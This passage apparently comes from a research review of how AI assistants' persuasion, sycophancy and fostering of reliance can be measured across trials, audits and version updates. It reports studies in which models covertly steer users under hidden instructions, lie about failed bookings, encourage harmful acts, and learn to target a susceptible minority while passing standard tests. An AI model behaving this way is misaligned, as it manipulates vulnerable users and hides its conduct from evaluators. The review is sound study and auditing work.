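The study's main limitation for learned influence is that the researchers instructed the model to persuade but did not train it to. An instruction produces whatever persuasion the model is already capable of, while training could find the phrasing that works best. It is less clear whether training on approval would encourage this kind of persuasion. The researchers generated an openly persuasive reply to each of 437 messages from users and compared it with the covert reply using a public reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will like. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher, so training on such scores would tend to discourage open persuasion. The comparison included no replies without persuasion, so it doesn't show whether training would favour covert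 persuasion over none.

The study is good evidence that a company that slipped one political topic into its assistant's instructions would change few users' views in two months, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of a habit the assistant shows in every conversation.

### Suspicion as an alarm

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant 0.128 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.120 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also less willing to recommend it and less inclined to keep using it, both by 0.113 SD. Each of these differences is more than three times the shift in their views on UBI.

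That makes perceived bias a promising warning sign. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.128 SD takes only one survey of about 960 people per group, a third of the number needed to detect the change in belief. Companies could not have detected the problem from the measures they already collect, because the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant about as much.

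The signal would probably be weaker in a real product. Participants had answered a question about UBI every week, so an assistant that also kept bringing it up would have stood out. The researchers added these ratings to their plan during the study and describe the analysis as exploratory, and the p-values were only just below 0.05 after correction for the number of questions. The ratings are also useful only for comparing groups. A randomly chosen person from the covert group would rate the assistant as more persuasive than a randomly chosen control user about 54% of the time, so one user's suspicion is almost no evidence.

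Ratings of bias can also rise when the assistant hasn't changed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some of them first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see the model as biased, although it had the same instructions for everyone. A politician's speech could have the same effect on millions of users in a week. Such a shift would distort a study that tracks one product's ratings over time, but not one that compares two versions randomly assigned to users over the same period.

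Influence that users do not notice is a more serious problem. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Participants' views moved towards those in the suggestions, and most did not notice the bias or its effect on them.

Noticing the bias doesn't give users much protection either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. People who recognised the bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, the strongest warning reduced persuasion by only 28%. Users' suspicions could alert a company to a problem, but those users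 would still need protecting.

### An assistant that agrees about everything

Unlike the planted UBI campaign, sycophancy can occur on any topic, so nearly everyone is exposed and the inverse-square penalty disappears. It also pushes people in different directions, so supporters and opponents of gun control can move apart while average support stays the same. Researchers therefore have to measure whether each person moved further towards the side they started on.

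*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o, then rated both again. One version affirmed their views, one challenged them, one had no special instructions, and one talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

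Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic version raised the extremity of people's views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging version lowered extremity by 2.28 points. If extremity and certainty scores have a similar spread, a study of certainty would need less than half as many people as a study of extremity, which strengthens the case for confidence ratings.

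The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, validating people and giving them facts that support their side. The one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. An assistant that stopped flattering people but still picked facts to suit them would therefore be less pleasant to talk to without reducing polarization.

Rathje and colleagues also found that people regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A company that monitored perceived bias might therefore withdraw a version that questioned people's views and keep one that entrenched them. Asking directly about agreement works much better. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 SD higher for sycophancy than chatbots with little of it, although these chatbots differed far more than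 successive versions of a real product would.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. A larger experiment found that an ordinary assistant can even bring people who lean in opposite directions closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then made their choice either after chatting with an assistant or without a chat. The assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD smaller with a chat than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted the reverse.

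A second version, told to be more sycophantic, brought people together less, though it didn't drive them apart compared with no chat. Both sets of experiments therefore suggest that more sycophancy leaves people further apart than less does, but they differ on whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than none. Familiarity with the topic may explain the difference. In an unfamiliar decision, even a slanted assistant tells people things they hadn't thought of, which may outweigh the slant, whereas most Americans have already heard the arguments on gun control. This explanation is a guess, because the type of decision made no clear difference within Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks.

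Greater certainty can also be justified, though researchers can't check this for opinions on abortion as they can for questions with a correct answer. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made people more accurate by 0.12 SD, and across all tasks it made them more confident in their choices, so some of that confidence was probably justified. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a study of 557 people trying to discover a hidden rule, reports that an ordinary chatbot raised confidence without bringing people closer to the rule.

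All of these effects were measured within minutes, like the effect of the open conversation about UBI, and they may fade just as quickly. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best available test of whether they last. Rathje and colleagues had found that brief sycophantic conversations inflate people's belief that they are better than average. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.06 SD in this belief (p = 0.263), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17. That rules out a large lasting effect, but the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.15 SD or more, so it could easily have missed one several times the size of the covert UBI effect.

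A company checking a new model would be looking for an even smaller effect, because two successive versions differ less than a sycophantic chatbot and one that talks about pets. If extremity scores have an SD of 20 points and the new version raises them by a fifth as much as the sycophantic chatbot did, the effect would be about 0.027 SD. Detecting it would take about 22,000 people per group, or about 4,500 if the company had asked participants about their views several times before the release.

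## Comparing one model version with the next

Companies update the models behind their assistants several times a year, and researchers can use each update to look for influence on users. In a replay audit, they send the same recorded prompts to the old and new versions and compare the replies. This can show that an assistant has started flattering people more, but not whether any user's beliefs, moods or preferences changed, because no users take part. Researchers can look for those changes by comparing users before and after the update, but something else may have caused them, such as a memory feature released the same week or the start of the school holidays.

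### Replaying the same prompts

In a replay audit alongside their trials, Kirk and colleagues sent 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, collected one reply per prompt, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). One unit of their steering dose λ had moved Llama's score by 2.39 points, so a year's rise equals about 0.4 units. The warm and cold models in their trial differed by 1.5 units on average, equivalent to nearly four years of increase at that rate. This conversion is rough, partly because the steering figure used scores from GPT-4o rather than GPT-4.1.

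The trend depends on GPT-4.1's scores. Scoring every model a point too high wouldn't change the trend, but errors that grow with release date would. For example, newer models may write longer replies, and GPT-4.1 might score longer replies as warmer. Kirk and colleagues had people rate conversations with the steered Llama model, and those ratings rose with the dose, but this doesn't check the scores of the other 100 models. To check those, people would have to rate a sample of replies from old and new models without knowing which were which.

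Another limitation is that the prompts came from a pool written by language models, and some prompts in that pool ask a model how it would respond in a situation instead of putting it in one. The trend also gives a little-used model the same weight as ChatGPT's default model, so it describes what developers released better than what a typical user encountered.

An audit of single replies misses anything that develops over a conversation. One solution is to script the user's side. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, did this to test the complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 conversations five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI grader scored all 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10, differences that could easily be due to chance. Recognition of crises improved from 8.41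 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They gave every model standing instructions to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in how warm the models are by default. GPT-5-mini also wasn't the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, since OpenAI listed the larger gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor.

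A scripted user can't react to what the assistant says, so the later messages may stop making sense as replies. Another model can play the user instead. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a model called Kimi K2 opened with one of 14 prompts about conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience and kept the conversation going for 20 turns. This is more realistic, but it is no longer a strict replay. If one version encourages the user slightly more at turn 2, the simulated user writes something different at turn 3, and by turn 20 the two versions are answering different messages. A difference in the totals then reflects both how each version replies and how its earlier replies changed the conversation. That may be an advantage for a study of influence, provided that Kimi K2 is misled about as easily as a person. Kirgis and colleagues did not check this against real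 conversations.

### The version that users actually meet

Most auditors send prompts through the API, the interface that programmers use to connect their software to a model, because it is easy to automate. Kirgis and colleagues also tested the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied each message across by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions and other bad behaviour per turn through the API as on the website. It also referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and behaved somewhat worse on the website.

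An audit through the API alone would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The study had only 14 conversations per condition, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for overall scores), but the main results held with either grader's scores.

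A model's name can stay the same when its version changes. Tests of GPT-5 through the API in mid-August 2025 found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated them in early October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. A simpler explanation than theirs, which treats this as a reversal within the same model, is that OpenAI had replaced the model. The API name they used, gpt-5-chat-latest, is meant to match whatever ChatGPT is running, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to improve its replies to people in distress. If the October tests came after that date, they used a different version from the August tests.

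A fixed copy of each version would prevent this confusion, but companies don't always offer one. The last dated copy of GPT-4o in the API is from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed the API name for the later versions in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer replay prompts to the GPT-4o that people were using in 2025, including the sycophantic April update. They can still analyse replies saved at the time, so it is worth running a standard set of prompts through every version while it is live, even before anyone has a question about it.

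### What companies publish about each version

OpenAI has published scores for emotional reliance since October 2025, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an AI grader found 50.7% of replies acceptable for the version of August 15 and 97.6% for the version of October 3, a 95% drop in the failure rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports smaller improvements by other measures. The failure rate in real conversations fell by about 80%, and clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on 507 difficult replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones.

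The 95% probably makes the new model look too good, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of messages, independently of each other. On a test consisting only of the old version's failures, the old version would score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better. The real bias must be smaller than this, since the August version passed half the test. Testing on a random sample of conversations, or on an equal number of failures from each version, would avoid the bias. OpenAI also trained the new model towards the same definitions of a good reply that it used for grading, and even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

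The 80% fall in "emotional reliance" failures means that ChatGPT encouraged reliance less often when the subject came up, not that users relied on it less. OpenAI's one figure about users is an estimate that 0.15% of those active in a given week show signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. That figure would be far more useful for comparing versions than the test scores if OpenAI measured it the same way before and after every update, and in groups that received the update at different times.

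OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that difficult test cases and live A/B tests can give conflicting results. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in both, though the A/B result had low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse in the test cases but clearly better in the A/B tests. OpenAI says the test cases are typically long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, while the A/B tests cover what people actually ask. The A/B tests are therefore the better guide to the effect on ordinary users, but failures are so rare that small tests give very imprecise estimates.

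Later scores don't form a continuous series. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol in every category of difficult prompt, and better on emotional reliance with users under 18. But OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the tests, graders and policies have changed. The cards therefore don't show how far ChatGPT changed between October 2025 and September 2026. A series of small declines, each within the noise of its own comparison, could go unnoticed. OpenAI could rule this out by running one unchanged test on every version it has kept.

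### Updating some users before others

To find out whether an update changed users, a company can give it to some of them earlier than others. Suppose a company picks half of its users at random to receive a new version in March and leaves the rest on the old one until April. It asks everyone the same questions about reliance, scored from 1 to 5. Average reliance rises from 2.10 to 2.25 in the early group and from 2.08 to 2.14 in the group still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

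(2.25 − 2.10) − (2.14 − 2.08) = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 points

The waiting group's rise of 0.06 is an estimate of the change that would have happened without the new version, for example because of a news story about AI or people's growing habit of using it. A company that updated everyone at once would see only the rise of 0.15 and might attribute all of it to the new version. If scores have an SD of 0.9, the difference of 0.09 is an effect of 0.1 SD, and detecting it would take hundreds of people per group even with good earlier measurements.

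The company can also check two predictions from a staggered rollout. When the late group gets the update in April, its reliance should jump by about as much as the early group's did. If the company then withdraws the update from the early group in May, that group's reliance should drop back, provided the effect is reversible. The table assumes that the effect appears in full within a month of the update, disappears within a month of its withdrawal, and adds to a steady rise of 0.06 a month.

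| | February, nobody updated | March, early group updated | April, both updated | May, withdrawn from early group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Late group | 2.08 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

An unrelated event could easily produce the difference in March, but only a strange one could produce all four. Real results will be less tidy. If reliance keeps growing with exposure, the early group will stay ahead in April because it has had the new version for longer. If the change in people lasts, as a new belief might, the early group will stay near 2.37 in May instead of falling to 2.28. A drop after the new version is withdrawn is therefore good evidence of influence, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence against it because the change may last.

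The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which economists call parallel trends. Random assignment makes this true on average, but companies often release updates first to paying subscribers or to particular countries. Suppose the early group consists of subscribers whose reliance was already rising by 0.12 points a month, twice as fast as everyone else's. The update would then have added only 0.03 points, and the estimate of 0.09 would be three times the true effect. Surveys from the months before the update would reveal the difference in trends, but not the effect of something that happened only to subscribers in the same month as the update, such as a price rise.

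Novelty is a problem even with random assignment. People may use a new version more because it is new, or dislike it because it is unfamiliar, and both reactions wear off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the appeal of warm models faded in this way. A company should therefore keep a group on the old version for months and see whether the difference settles. It could also randomly assign either version to people who have never used the assistant, to whom both are equally new.

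Users may also refuse the version they are given. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found participants who responded to updates by writing instructions to restore their companion's old behaviour or by moving to another company's assistant. Other users return to the old version if the company leaves it available. These people probably care most about the assistant's manner, so a company that dropped them from its analysis would lose the users it most needs to study. It should compare all users by the version they were originally assigned, including those who have left.

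Finally, the assistant can change without any new model. Companies edit standing instructions without announcing it, and they can send a message to a different model from the one the user chose. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, and Wu reports that the head of ChatGPT later confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation. A user assigned to GPT-4o might therefore have talked to GPT-5 in the emotional conversations that a study of reliance is meant to examine. A small daily replay audit of each group's assistant would reveal many such changes, and a dated log of instructions and routing rules would explain them.

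### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company releasing a more sycophantic version of a model and then withdrawing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined a new reward signal based on users' ratings with better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

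OpenAI's checks before release included offline tests, safety tests, hands-on use by experts and small A/B tests. The offline tests, which score a model's replies to prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

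These A/B tests could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the tests mainly showed that the training had worked. An independent check would have measured an outcome that the training did not reward, such as whether people still thought a week later that the advice was good.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable metrics over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

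The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, and the unmodified update was available to all of them for only about two days. A weekly survey would have mixed data from four different states of the assistant.

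Neither account reports any measurement of users' beliefs, moods or reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI measured what people did with the model and whether they liked its replies. It monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, which was long enough to see that the model was misbehaving. Nobody outside the company can now find out whether someone who asked about quitting a job that weekend became more certain about the decision.

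OpenAI's A/B test gave some users the new, sycophantic version before the general release, so they had it for longer, while a comparison group stayed on the old one. If OpenAI still has the assignment records and conversations, it could compare what the two groups did later, for instance whether the early group went on to ask for more personal advice. This would be a fairer test than any comparison of all users before and after that weekend, though the groups may be too small, and the exposure too short, to show anything.

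OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. These changes make a repeat of this failure less likely, but they do not include any measurement of users, so an update could pass the tests and be released even if it shifted users' beliefs, moods or preferences.

### Losing a familiar model

When companies take a model away, some users react as if they had lost a person. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly colder GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and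 from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

These are shares of posts, so they could rise a lot without many users changing their mood. Suppose there were 20 negative posts for every 80 others before the GPT-5 update. If the 80 stayed the same and upset users wrote 39 instead of 20, the negative share would reach 33%. For Replika, negative posts would have to roughly quadruple to produce its rise, from 13 to 53 for every 87 others. People who had never posted may also have joined in to complain. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, so some users may have posted their worries in the "before" period, which would make the change look smaller.

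The distress is good evidence that some people were attached to these models, but it shows little about how they became attached. GPT-4o's warmth may have made people attached, or people who wanted a warm companion may have found GPT-4o and stayed with it, and they would grieve in either case. De Freitas similarly notes that these users may have had fewer friends offline to begin with, and suspects that both this and the design of the apps matter. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence on this question because it assigned warmth at random and found that warmth increased attachment.

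Users can miss a model for reasons other than emotional attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and finds signs of a relationship with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had spent months adapting their work to GPT-4o and lost access without notice, or objected to losing the choice of model. A writer, for example, may be angry because carefully tuned prompts have stopped working.

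OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of removing it in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. When announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, since most users had no access to it. The remaining users were also an extremely selected group, because they had seen the default model change, found the old one in a menu and gone back to it for months. Their reaction to the retirement, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described as a revolt, can't show how GPT-4o affected the hundreds of millions of people who used it during its 451 days as the default.

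OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance, though nothing in the published results connects that to the feedback. If people become attached to one version and their complaints make the next one more like it, influence can pass from version to version without any thumbs-up ratings. Comparing neighbouring versions would then show little difference and miss the effect they share.

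A developer could use a model's retirement to study how users respond to losing it. OpenAI gave everyone about two weeks' notice and then removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT use on a single date, which left no comparison group. If it had removed the model from randomly chosen groups of users over several weeks, it could have measured how long the distress lasted, whether people saw more of their friends, and whether they moved to another chatbot. Users who kept the model for a few extra weeks would probably not have objected.

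### Who can run these tests

Outsiders can run replay audits on the versions they can access. They can also survey a panel of users every month, and a large enough panel would show whether people's answers shifted around the release of an update. But outsiders usually lack a comparison group, because they don't know who received the new version when, or whether the company chose those people at random. Panel members could share their conversations or install a browser extension that records the model name displayed for each reply, but this wouldn't show an unannounced change to the model's instructions.

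Companies hold the assignment logs, old models, histories of standing instructions and conversations that outside researchers lack. They also have reasons not to look, since a finding that an update made users more dependent could be expensive. A company could share the work with an outside group by assigning the update at random and giving the group the assignment list for users who have agreed to take part. The researchers would choose which outcomes to measure themselves, survey those users and publish the results whatever they were, without the company having to hand over any conversations.

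In the study by Phang and colleagues, OpenAI takes the position that users should opt in to experiments on emotional well-being. That is reasonable for a trial that deliberately gives people a version its designers think may be harmful, but it is harder to apply to ordinary updates. OpenAI doesn't mention an opt-in when describing its A/B tests, and an update eventually reaches everyone whether or not they agreed. Under a strict opt-in rule, a company could change the assistant for hundreds of millions of people without their consent, but couldn't survey a random sample of them about the effects.

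A company can respect the principle by asking for consent to the measurement. It would invite users to a long-running panel before any update, tell them that versions may reach them at different times and that surveys will cover mood and reliance, and let them leave whenever they like. It would then randomise when each member received an update. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the result might not apply to everyone, but comparing volunteers who received the update early with those who received it late would still be fair. It would be unfair to compare volunteers with users who declined. The opt-in "alpha" testing that OpenAI proposed after the April update has the same problem, because people who sign up to try a new model early are probably already keener on the assistant than most users.

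## Tracing an effect back to training

Suppose a trial has shown that Dana's assistant makes people like her more reliant on it, and a replay audit has found that the new version offers more often than the old one to make the next decision too. The influence counts as learned only if this habit became more common because training rewarded it. Assistants can also pick up habits in other ways, so the table lists the main sources and a test for each.

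| Possible source | Test | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text or example replies | Compare saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of training | The example replies may come from another assistant that approval had already shaped |
| A designer's instruction | Send the same prompts with the instruction removed | Outsiders rarely see the standing instructions |
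| Paid raters' tastes | Check whether the score built from their ratings favours replies with the habit | Raters and users often like the same things |
| Reward from users | Retrain without the users' signal and keep everything else the same | Removing one signal gives the others more weight |

### Before and after each stage

Companies rarely release copies of a model from partway through training, so outsiders study open models whose developers release them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three of these models for sycophancy after every major training stage. The models learned first from raw text, then from example replies, and then in a preference stage, which used pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Two of the three, including OLMo 3, then had a final stage that mainly rewarded answers a program can check. The table gives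 OLMo 3's sycophancy scores in per cent.

| Behaviour | Raw text only | After example replies | After preference pairs | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user on a matter of opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the preference stage. Across the three models and three tests, that stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later rise, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in OLMo 3's final stage, and human approval does not obviously explain it.

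*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for the same family of models, with OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubling in the preference stage. Both results can be right, but the two papers must be measuring different behaviours, because a rate can double only if it starts below 50%, and all three scores Yang and colleagues measured were already above 60%. "Sycophancy" is therefore too broad a label for this kind of test, and a company worried about Dana should test specifically for offers to decide.

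Neither paper tests the effect of users' approval. Much of the preference data for these models came from other models: either a GPT model picked the better reply, or the reply from the stronger of two models was preferred. A model can also become more sycophantic in a preference stage even if nobody preferred a sycophantic reply. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* trained 15 models on pairs of replies from different "teacher" models. The sycophancy of each new model depended closely on how much more sycophantic the preferred teacher was than the rejected one, even when the data was neutral.

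The finding that imitation comes first has a similar weakness. If the example replies came from an assistant that had already learned to flatter people for approval, the new model would copy the flattery, and approval would still be the original cause. Comparing training stages can show when a habit appeared, but explaining why it appeared requires other evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) improves on this method by comparing sibling models, which developers trained differently from the same starting point, in a study of 741 saved copies from 30 model lineages.

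### Removing the instruction

A designer's instruction is the easiest source to rule out if you can delete it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tested what happens when one is added. They gave 15 models 540 everyday choices between two options, recorded which option each model recommended without such an instruction, and then instructed it to steer the customer to the other. In one case, an airline's assistant recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 tries. Once instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's shortage of money as a reason to take it.

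Among the nine open models, a one-sentence instruction raised the share of replies that pushed the less favoured option from 13.9% to 54.1%. Such an instruction can therefore produce behaviour that looks like a trained habit of exploiting people. It doesn't work on every model. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the assigned option in at most 2.1% of replies.

Such an instruction is hard to recognise from the conversation alone. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell instructed pushes from spontaneous ones. When the instruction also told the assistant to hide its goal, a classifier trained on openly stated goals ranked an instructed push above a spontaneous one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. An investigator who has suspicious transcripts therefore still needs to see the assistant's standing instructions before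 attributing the behaviour to training.

### A known positive case

Williams and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by doing the training themselves. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users played by other language models, which also gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with the new model. The simulations covered four kinds of use.

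| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that the user already wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
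| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, although the model at first behaved almost entirely properly except in some of the advice conversations. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too. Since the starting model and the ratings are both known, this is strong evidence that training produced the behaviour by rewarding it. In the advice setting, the simulated users also changed what they did. But no real people took part, and the researchers concede that the feedback in that setting is unrealistic.

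In the more worrying experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting susceptible. Most users had a background that made them independent, and they gave harmful encouragement low ratings. The rest came across as gullible or overdependent and rated it highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else proper advice.

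A model can learn this even if the other 98% of users rate the behaviour poorly. Suppose encouragement gains 10 points of reward with a susceptible user and loses 10 with anyone else. A model that treated everyone alike would average 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.6 points for encouraging people, so training would suppress the behaviour. A model that can tell the two kinds of user apart gains 10 points each time it encourages a susceptible one, and the other users' ratings don't offset this because they apply to different prompts. The simulated users' backgrounds made them fairly easy to tell apart, and real users would give less complete clues, but the result also held when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

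Standard tests mostly failed to detect what the model had learned. With 2% of users susceptible, its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training material, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel.

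### Looking for a susceptible minority

A survey of all users would almost certainly miss such behaviour. If 2% of users shift by 0.5 SD and the rest not at all, the average shift is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD. By the sample-size formula used for the UBI study, detecting that shift would take 15.7 / 0.01², or about 157,000 people per group. If researchers could identify the susceptible users beforehand and recruit only those, they would need 15.7 / 0.5², or about 63 per group.

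A realistic screening questionnaire falls between these extremes. If it flagged 80% of susceptible users and 5% of everyone else, it would flag 16 susceptible users and 49 others in every 1,000. About a quarter of the people in the trial would then be susceptible, and the average effect would be 0.12 SD. The trial would need about 1,040 people per group. To find them, the researchers would have to screen about 32,000 users, which is hard for a university but easy for a company.

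It is cheaper still to start with the assistant and test whether it treats different types of user differently. Jiang and colleagues provide a good design. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The same approach could test a stage of training:

targeting = (rate after − rate before, vulnerable users) − (rate after − rate before, matched users)

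The rate is the share of replies that show the suspect behaviour. If training left it at 10% for the matched users and raised it to 30% for the vulnerable ones, about 60 replies to each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, without giving anyone a questionnaire.

A good assistant should also treat people differently, for example by being gentler with someone who is upset, so the test has to count something specific and undesirable. Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative only if it used what the customer had disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take the assigned option. Among the open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for customers who disclosed distress than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. The increase was no larger for customers with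 nobody to talk to, and it was slightly smaller for those who admitted to knowing little than for the well informed.

So models can already recognise a vulnerable user from one sentence and act on it, which makes the targeting in the simulations more believable, though here the motive came from an instruction. The results were also uneven, so an auditor who tested only for loneliness or ignorance would have missed the problem. Developers have an advantage because they hold the training conversations and can check which kinds of user rated bad replies highly, then write test prompts to match.

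### Training on real users' signals

Chai, an app for talking to chatbot characters, published an early experiment on real users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a scoring model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply and whether the user would press the button to get a different one. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

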